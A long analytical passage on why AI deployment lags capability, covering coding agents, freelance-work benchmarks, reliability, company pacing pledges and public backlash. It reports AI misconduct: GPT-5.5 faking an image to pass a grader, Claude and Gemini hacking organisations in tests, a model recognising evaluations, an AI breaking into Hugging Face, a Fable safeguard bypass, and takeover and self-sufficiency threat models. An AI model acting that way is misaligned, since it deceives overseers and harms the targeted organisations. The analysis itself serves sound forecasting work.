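Programmers usually choose their own tools as well. A programmer who wants to stop approving each step can change a setting, whereas a claims clerk has to persuade the security, legal and finance departments. One programmer can therefore complete several stages of the funnel in an afternoon. The main exceptions are at companies that restrict which agents staff may use on confidential code.

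Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, gave another reason in an October 2025 interview with Patel. Code is text, which language models handle best, and programmers already had software that shows what an agent has changed. Slides are visual, and no standard tool shows the differences between two versions, so someone has to build one first.

Patel doubted that text was the whole explanation. Models had also struggled to do useful work for Patel on rewriting transcripts and choosing clips from them, which are purely text tasks. A friend had tried many ways to get models to write good flashcards and was never satisfied. Nobody has an automatic test for a good flashcard, so these cases fit the view that being able to check the output matters more than whether it is text.

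Automatic tests, however, speed up the adoption of coding agents in two ways. They give users a reason to trust the agent, which shortens the institutional stages. They also let a computer mark millions of attempts, so AI companies can train models by trial and error and the models gain the ability sooner. The economist Robin Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that many people explain the faster gains in mathematics and coding this way. Fast adoption in coding therefore can't show whether other offices lag because of their institutions or because the models lack the ability.

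### The case that ability is missing

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called the diffusion argument "cope" and argued that companies hadn't deployed AI widely outside coding because the models couldn't do enough of the work. In his view, companies would bring in a model as capable as a person faster than a new employee, because it could read their messages and files within minutes and pick up what their other AI workers had learned. Hiring a person is also risky because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, but they could make any number of copies of a model that had already worked well.

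Patel thought the missing ability was learning on the job. He gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said this was a standard problem and a model could easily be trained for it. Patel replied, in effect, that having to train a model for each task was the problem, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job has hundreds of small tasks like this that change from day to day. A person learns them from a few corrections, but a company would have to set up a training process for each.

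Patel's other evidence was revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue was ten thousand times too small for models that could replace them. The gap has narrowed a lot since then. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026, about 1/300 of $30 trillion in wages. But slow institutions would keep revenue low just as missing ability would, so we can't tell from revenue alone which is the cause.

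The comparison with hiring also leaves out Barnett's point that employers know far more about the reliability of people than of AI. If an insurer replaced 100 clerks with copies of one model, all 100 copies might make the same mistake on the same day. The vetting advantage Patel describes makes copies cheaper to hire, but it also means that an error in vetting does more damage.

The diabetic eye test is a clear counterexample to Patel's argument, because it needed no further ability after its authorisation, but Medicare still took 45 months to set a national price for it. The argument is strongest where a firm can buy the work without a third party having to approve or pay for it, which is true of most of the office work in question.

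### The cost of each extra nine

Unreliability fits both accounts, since an unreliable agent lacks an ability and also gives an institution good reason to hesitate. At the start of 2025, in comments added to the 2023 dialogue on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra took the problem more seriously than before. AI had improved on tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as Cotra expected, and programmers were using it after only a moderate delay. But Cotra had also expected agents to be able to book flights, reserve restaurants and shop before they could do coding tasks of more than an hour, and no everyday assistant of that kind had appeared that Cotra wanted to use.

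Sceptics had told Cotra that people wouldn't use AI in the real world because it was too unreliable and risky. Cotra had dismissed this objection before but now gave it some weight, treating the missing assistants as at least some evidence for longer timelines. Cotra would have shared Kokotajlo's short timeline after seeing both the faster progress and the assistants. Kokotajlo thought the absence of assistants mattered very little.

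Karpathy described the underlying difficulty to Patel as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine. Reaching 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% takes two, three and four nines, and Karpathy thinks each takes about the same amount of work. The number of nines is:

nines = −log₁₀(failure rate)

If each nine of reliability takes y years, going from one nine to n nines takes (n − 1) × y years. Karpathy thought his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, or 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. At that pace, an agent that settles 90% of claims correctly would need another 5 to 7.5 years to reach 99.99%.

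The technical timeline doesn't appear in that formula, so the march of nines produces a fixed lag, as does the doubling formula for harder requirements. This lag may not be a deployment lag. If the standard is a clerk who gets 99.99% of claims right, an agent that gets 90% right hasn't reached its capability date, and the years it takes to close that gap belong in the technical timeline.

In the same interview, Patel suggested that later fields might go faster. Self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now have from the start. Moving AI into a new kind of office might therefore be like taking a working taxi service to a new city. Waymo did that in under a year in three cities in 2026. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this ability the models start with, and thought they still had many gaps.

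Karpathy also expected companies to reduce supervision gradually. He thought call centres were a good place to look for this, since employees there handle short, similar, purely digital tasks. He pictured AI taking 80% of the calls and passing the rest to people who each supervise about five AI systems. He also expected some companies to cut staff too early and rehire. AI could therefore be handling most calls years before call centres operate without staff.

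### Freelance projects

If ability is what's missing, as Patel argues, AI should fail at most realistic office work when tested on it. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance jobs. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. That averages about 25 hours and $580 per project. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

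| Date | Best result | Projects matched, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The earlier figures support Patel's claim in December 2025 that the models couldn't do the work. The best agent at that time failed at 39 of every 40 projects, which was reason enough for clients to avoid it, without any institutional reason. Anyone who measured a deployment lag for freelance design then would have been measuring the models' lack of ability.

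Part of the improvement came from how the testers ran the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it passed review. A customer who typed the same brief into a chatbot would have got much worse results. Setting up such a system is the kind of integration work that delays adoption, though a vendor can do it once for many customers.

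The index also shows how hard office work is to check. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. But it passed far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice. Clients who can't rely on automatic checks have to pay someone to check the work.

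By a rough calculation, a client would save money by trying such an agent first if it succeeds on more than about 26% of projects. Suppose an attempt costs $150, the budget the testers allowed Fable 5 for each project, and a professional does the job for $580 if the AI fails. Trying the AI first then costs 150 + (1 − p) × 580 dollars on average, where p is its success rate, compared with $580 for going straight to the professional. At a success rate of 15.8%, the client would lose around $60 a project. At 41.3%, the client would save around $90, less the cost of inspecting the work.

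By this estimate, supervised use of AI for ordinary freelance projects became cost-effective only in the second half of 2026, and it may still not be if inspection takes an expert more than about an hour. Unsupervised use is still not viable, because a client who never checked the work would accept bad work in most cases. Clients could start sooner on the kinds of project that AI usually gets right, but the average doesn't show how many of those there are.

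### Ordinary work tasks

Results differ on shorter tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's job descriptions. People with experience of each job rated the work from 1 to 9 by how a manager would receive it. A score of 7 or more meant that the manager could use the work without editing it.

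Across all the models, 60% of the results scored at least 7, about half were as good as an average worker's and 27% were better. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of usable results from the best models rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Yet at the end of 2025 people did only 5.7% of work tasks with any help from AI. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the study covered only tasks that involved a substantial amount of text and where a language model seemed likely to save time. But the gap is more than ten to one, and only a very large adjustment would close it.

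This is the section's best evidence for an institutional lag, but it is easy to overstate. Each model received a complete written task, whereas an employee would have to collect the relevant facts, remember the company's habits and explain both to the AI. For a ten-minute task, that may take longer than doing the work. The raters also judged single answers, while a job consists of many tasks that depend on each other. If handling a claim takes five steps and AI has an independent 70% chance of getting each one right, it gets the whole claim right only 17% of the time.

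Mertens and colleagues found that doubling a task's length lowered AI's success rate by only about two percentage points. A small gain in success therefore greatly increases the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate. That length doubled every 2.7 months, while the failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. A forecaster using these data will predict a short delay if they assume that institutions are waiting for AI to handle longer tasks, and a long delay if they assume that institutions are waiting for it to make fewer errors.

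Starting from a failure rate of 30% in the third quarter of 2025, the trend gives these dates:

| Required success rate | Halvings of the failure rate | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.5 to 4.4 | 2029 to 2030 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 11 to 14 | 2036 to 2039 |
| 99.9% | 8.2 | 18 to 23 | 2043 to 2048 |

Each additional nine of reliability means cutting the failure rate tenfold, which takes about 3.3 halvings. Each nine after the first would therefore take seven to nine years, far slower than Karpathy's experience at Tesla. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% in 2030, where their projection stops. They consider this the fast end of the possible outcomes because it assumes that progress doesn't slow.

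Progress has since sped up, at least on whole projects. The failure rate on the Remote Labor Index fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in thirteen months, a halving time of about a year and a half, and most of the fall came in the last few months. The task study's data end before any of the models responsible for that fall came out. Some of the remaining failures in the task study may reflect raters' tastes, which no improvement in AI would remove. The dates for 99% and above are therefore probably too late, but a forecaster would still expect the last nines of reliability to take longer than the first.

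Mertens and colleagues see the gradual improvement as a reason to expect gradual automation. Matthias Mertens told MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* that the change is like "the water rising around everyone, step by step". If that is right, there is no single date when AI becomes able to do office work, and a deployment-lag multiplier would have to apply to a particular task at a particular success rate.

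### Whether use has followed

If missing ability caused the delay, companies should start handing over work in video, design and architecture soon after AI can do it, as programmers did in 2025. If institutions caused the delay, AI's score on the index should keep rising for years while clients go on hiring people for the same projects.

Early signs are mixed. The share of Claude Code sessions spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20% between October 2025 and April 2026, and Anthropic found that management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups of users outside software. People in other occupations who used it to produce code succeeded almost as often as software engineers. People outside software were using a programmers' tool for their own work as it became capable enough, apparently without waiting for their employers to redesign anything. But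 these users sought out an agent, and a person still gives the instructions in each session.

Hanson sees much less. In November 2026 he wrote that AI didn't seem to be gaining much traction in most other jobs and that AI companies' revenue from customers had plateaued. He also doubted the gains in coding, because he would expect total pay for programmers to rise noticeably if AI made them much more productive, and it had not. That inference depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. If demand grows by less than productivity, total pay for programmers would fall.

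This evidence is hard to interpret because tests differ from jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Attempts to measure it include a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Projects in the Remote Labor Index are still fairly clean, because the client has already written the brief and gathered the files. So even if AI scored near 100% on the index, someone could still argue that it lacked the ability needed for most jobs.

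If every case of slow adoption counts as proof of a missing ability, no evidence could ever show an institutional lag, which is a weakness in the objection. Patel partly accepted this criticism in 2025, but argued that it is reasonable to raise the standard when a model that once looked sufficient turns out not to be. In 2020, Gemini 3 would have seemed able to automate half of knowledge work. A forecaster can avoid the problem only by fixing the job and the required success rate in advance, as with driverless cars.

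### Patel's change of mind

In November 2026 Patel abandoned the long timeline but kept the explanation. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

In 2025 Patel found it very implausible that AI without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. Progress in mathematics was the main reason he changed his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argued that AI research is as easy to check as mathematics, because a company can measure whether a new method makes a model better at predicting text. Progress in AI research alone could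 then produce models that learn as people do.

Eleven days later, Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like this. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that they learn poorly, which limits how productive they can be. Patel wrote that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". Patel estimates that information technology is about 1% of the economy, and well-defined coding is a small part of that.

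So Patel moved the capability date but kept the lag close to zero. On this view, the insurer whose system is due in December 2030 would settle claims without a clerk soon afterwards, perhaps in 2031. A multiplier of 2.5 gives 2036. Landay's five to ten years, counted from 2026, also gives a range of 2031 to 2036.

Arvind Narayanan disagrees about what happens after the capability arrives. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, he took seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself but argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His research group studies what besides capability determines whether people can use an agent. If he is right, an insurer in 2031 could have a system that matches its best clerks and still not have settled who pays for the system's mistakes.

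## When the stages are skipped, shortened or lengthened

The six-year lag in the insurance example assumes that pilots, approvals and supervised use take as long for a highly capable system as for a mediocre one. The lag could be shorter or longer than that. A sufficiently capable AI might not need an insurer to adopt it, and AI companies can use a new model in their own research within days. But rapid progress also alarms regulators and voters, who can add new stages.

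### Working without an employer's decision

Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett's 2021 post, pointed out that a normal technology needs people who know how to use it and people who decide to use it. He thought that an AI able to do nearly every part of a human job, better and more cheaply, would need neither. It could learn a role the way a highly skilled immigrant does, who finds work in weeks, not decades. If no employer wanted it, it could start companies, build factories and invest the profits in more companies.

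In the three-stage example, a new insurer that AI ran from the start would have no pilot to run and no clerks to check the system's work. Only the two years of approval would be left, because a new insurer still needs a licence, and the multiplier would fall from 2.5 to 1.5. Unlike an immigrant, an AI system can't legally sign a contract or answer for mistakes in court, so a person or a company would still have to own the firm and accept the liability.

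One reader asked Byrnes whether AI slightly less able to step into jobs would come first. Byrnes agreed, but thought this weakened Barnett's case, presumably because weaker systems would start to change the economy sooner. Weaker systems could either shorten or lengthen the lag for better ones. An insurer that has checked a weaker system's work for five years knows which claims need a person, and may soon let a better system work alone. But if a state has responded to the weaker system's mistakes by requiring a signature on every refusal, the better system must pass an extra stage.

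Another reader expected AI to take over one class of job at a time, beginning with work that a computer can simulate and score reliably, such as strategy games. Driving is harder to score, because a car can reach its destination but do more damage to itself than the ride was worth. Work that depends on how people behave would come last. If so, no single system would arrive ready for every job, and each class of job would go through its own funnel.

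### Danger before adoption

In comments on the 2023 dialogue about AI timelines, Daniel Kokotajlo put four events in order:

1. AI can do 99% of the tasks that people did remotely in 2023.
2. AI can overpower humanity.
3. AI can do 99% of all 2023 tasks, including physical ones.
4. AI is actually doing 99% of those tasks.

Kokotajlo expected the first three within the same year, possibly the same month, and the fourth later. Overpowering people would probably require an agent that can do original research, but not the advanced robots needed for physical work. It certainly wouldn't require employers to have replaced their staff.

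If Kokotajlo is right, the insurer's six years of pilots and approvals begin at about the time AI becomes dangerous. Multiplying a four-year timeline by 2.5 might give a fair estimate of when claims departments will change, but it is almost no help in predicting when the danger starts, because a system can be dangerous without having customers. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates "capabilities takeoff", how fast AI improves around the time it matches people, from "impact takeoff", how fast its effects grow in a particular domain. Deployment decisions affect impact takeoff much more. The post's guess is that AI would take less than a year to get from matching people to superintelligence unless humanity chose to go slower.

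Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise. They distinguish intelligence (the ability to think) from power (the ability to make things happen), and argue that institutions can limit how much power they give to AI. On that view, the main thing to watch is how much access companies and governments grant.

Several incidents in 2026 showed that AI can do some damage before any customer grants it access. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. No customer's security review could have stopped these attacks, since the systems were still in testing. The attacks were very far from overpowering humanity, though, and they don't show whether research ability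 would be enough to do so.

### How long AI would need people

Kokotajlo added that AI systems able to overpower people would plausibly wait to kill them until the systems no longer needed human workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI would reach that point. Cotra, who works at METR, defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. She thinks such AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

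Lee's reasons are mostly about deployment. Six years before the debate, he had watched Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee thinks this is partly because of repairs, the people needed to look after the robots, and thin profits. He expects humanoid robots to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or more cheap, repairable machines.

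Cotra thinks poor software holds humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do, so better AI could make existing robot models useful quickly. If manufacturers build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year, they will have built about 20 million after ten more years, and 100 million a little over two years later. That is within Lee's range, so they disagree less about how fast production will grow than about whether that growth has started. Lee doesn't count today's robots, because their hands are too crude and they break down too often.

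They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, or that AI will be able to work it out by trial and error.

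Slow adoption in mines and chip plants would therefore delay self-sufficient AI, but not AI that could overpower people. Cotra considers it possible that AI would invent another route to self-sufficiency, such as tiny machines that copy themselves, which would shorten the delay.

Cotra also proposes tracking how many people AI still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If the number fell to a few thousand, AI could get by with people it had coerced or recruited. Lee thinks AI might be able to direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before it is fully self-sufficient, but that it would need far more than a few thousand workers. For this risk, the number of people AI depends on would be a better measure than the share of companies that use it.

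### Waiting periods inside AI companies

An AI company's researchers can try a new model as soon as it works, but in 2026 some companies began to delay themselves.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, partly because progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and announced voluntary steps. Under one of these, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this promise and considers the wait hopelessly short.

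Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest part of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

OpenAI stopped at a later stage. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI had also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that an Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers couldn't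 tell whether that model was safe, partly because it recognised about half of its tests as tests, and OpenAI released it anyway.

These stages differ from an insurer's because the company that wants to use the system also decides when it has passed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the training would have started, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Competition gives companies a reason to cut the stages short. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

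### How much of a delay carries through

A six-week delay in training might seem to postpone everything after it by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind the figure makes the effect slightly too small. That is about 5–7% of the delay. The AI Futures Project also modelled the waiting periods, assuming that companies apply them to every new model:

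| Delay | Effect on the Superhuman AI Researcher | Effect on AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before each new model does capabilities research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The training delay has little effect because staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and use the models they already have. When training starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned since November. The company loses only the extra progress it would have made by having one new model six weeks earlier.

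When each model helps to build the next, a wait before each one is used slows every generation. Suppose a new model can do the research for its successor in 30 days, and the previous model works half as fast. During a 14-day wait, the old model does the research that the new one could do in seven days. The new model then needs another 23 days, so the research takes 37 days instead of 30. Each wait therefore adds half its length to the schedule, and after four generations the delay is four weeks.

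This example uses invented numbers, but it shows why waiting periods become more effective as progress speeds up. If the old model worked at only a tenth of the new one's speed, the 14-day wait would delay progress by nearly 13 days. Häggström supposes that the dangerous stretch of progress will take six more generations of Claude. Six waits would then total twelve weeks, but they would delay progress by somewhat less because the old models keep working.

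A lasting cut in resources has a much larger effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models time horizons as depending on computing power and on better algorithms, which themselves take computing power to find. If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of time horizons. Five doublings that would have taken 20 months, at four months each, would then take 40. The model assumes that AI can't keep accelerating through better software alone, which the paper calls contestable.

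Companies might also make up for lost time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training would lead to rapid progress later only if it ended suddenly and developers could catch up to where they would have been without it. Because developers could catch up, felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause may add no time during the most dangerous period if it ends before that period starts.

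ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that holding back finished models for safety tests doesn't slow the growth of a company's own capabilities, but it can slow other companies. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model for six more months, their Chinese competitors would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so a longer deployment lag in one country would lengthen the technical timeline in another.

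### Friction that grows with speed

Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that faster progress creates more friction, which then slows progress down. One of three sources of friction is the AI company itself. A company that gains customers very quickly has to hire people for support, marketing and legal work, and may become worse at research. Leicht considers this the weakest of the three.

Another is computing power. Its supply in any year depends mostly on decisions made years earlier, so the more of it customers use, the less is left for developing AI. If agents can work for twice as long and people use them twice as much, the agents need four times the computing power. Falling costs will offset some of that, but Leicht expects important users to keep choosing the best and most expensive models.

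The last is public backlash. Leicht compares the automation of weaving, which was sudden and led to violent uprisings, with that of farming, which was slow enough for workers to move to cities and find other jobs. Abrupt job losses would put governments under pressure to crack down, even during a race with China.

Leicht says that forecasters shouldn't respond by adding a fixed number of years, because the friction depends on the speed. It would also be wrong to use a constant multiplier, which shortens the lag when progress is fast. Suppose that the insurer's system arrives in December 2028, two years from now instead of four:

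| How the lag responds | Lag | Autonomous use |
|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier of 2.5 | 3 years | December 2031 |
| Fixed lag | 6 years | December 2034 |
| Extra friction cancels the whole gain | 8 years | December 2036 |

Leicht's argument implies a lag of more than six years, but it gives no reason to prefer eight years to seven, because Leicht doesn't estimate how quickly friction grows.

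Events in 2026 offer a partial test. On a Friday evening in June, the White House used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173* reports that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking it to fix some code. The models were still offline a week later. An insurer that processed claims with Fable would have lost access without warning, and might reasonably have kept more clerks afterwards. But Anthropic was releasing successors to both models by November.

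Public opinion has moved as Leicht predicted. Rodriguez says that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how anger about data centres merged with safety fears after OpenAI's AI broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. Byrnes suggested in 2021 that politicians would find the will to regulate AI research only after systems accidentally escaped from laboratories, which is close to what happened.

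Some of the calls for ways to slow AI development come from inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

New laws could lengthen or shorten the lag. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require companies to report risks from their internal use of AI and create an emergency power to shut systems down. It would also permanently override state laws, which could remove some of the obstacles companies face now. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the government be ready to steer companies away from the riskiest research and towards safety work or the spread of existing AI. If that succeeded, dangerous capabilities would arrive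 later and ordinary businesses would adopt AI sooner.

So far the friction has delayed releases much more than research. METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic covers the same months when the political backlash grew. Leicht's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a longer deployment lag than to expect slower technical progress.

### When ability depends on use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new technique to its effects into four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their paper, Narayanan gives language models as an example of invention and AI code editors as an example of innovation. They argue that in many fields developers can improve a system only by learning from its use, so each round of progress has to wait for people to adopt the last one. If they are right, the lag recurs in every round,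 so a multiplier is appropriate.

Suppose a claims system needs four rounds of improvement. Each takes one year in the laboratory, followed by a year and a half of use at real insurers to collect the data for the next. A forecaster who counts only the laboratory work expects four years. In fact the final version is ready after 8.5 years, and insurers have spent a year and a half using it by year ten. That is 2.5 times the original forecast. If the system needed eight rounds, the forecaster would expect eight years and the real figure would be twenty, which is again 2.5 times as long. With b years of laboratory work and e years of use in each round, the multiplier is:

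m = 1 + e/b

The multiplier stays correct as time passes. After two rounds, two years of laboratory work remain, and multiplying them by 2.5 gives the correct five years. But it applies only to a forecast that leaves out the periods of use. Measured from the real capability date, the lag is a year and a half and the timeline multiplier is 10/8.5, or about 1.2. A forecaster who extrapolates from the record of released models has probably already included some of the waiting. If developers overlap the rounds, starting each new version halfway through the previous version's period of use, the total falls from ten years to 7.75.

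Medicine provides some support for the argument. A sepsis-detection tool made by the health-records company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Developers could have learned this only by using it in hospitals. By contrast, the chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself.

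Steve Newman, writing in Second Thoughts, concluded that the case for slow progress rests mostly on "one prediction and one choice". The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep supervising AI even when it becomes tempting to stop. Newman thought history supported the argument. But he noted that some abilities, such as coding, are easier to develop in a laboratory, and that companies willing to ignore the usual caution might outcompete the rest, as Uber did with taxis.

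AI use also affects development through funding. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will fund a larger system and see what it earns before deciding whether to fund the next. Progress would then depend on revenue from customers, even where developers learn nothing from them. But customers can pay for supervised use, so investors needn't wait for unsupervised use.

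Progress in AI research is the best evidence against a universal feedback multiplier. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3, and that some of the progress was in unreleased models. Anthropic's staff were using those models, so capability still depended on use, but on use by one company over days or weeks rather than by a whole industry over years. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report.

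This acceleration doesn't show that claims handling can improve the same way, because insurers can't check results as quickly as AI researchers can. AI good enough at research might eventually find ways to learn from far fewer cases, which would shorten the periods of use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that a gradual start would not prove AI will keep following the pattern of older technologies.

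Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent account depends less on feedback. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. These examples are evidence of a long lag, but not of one that grows with development time. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.
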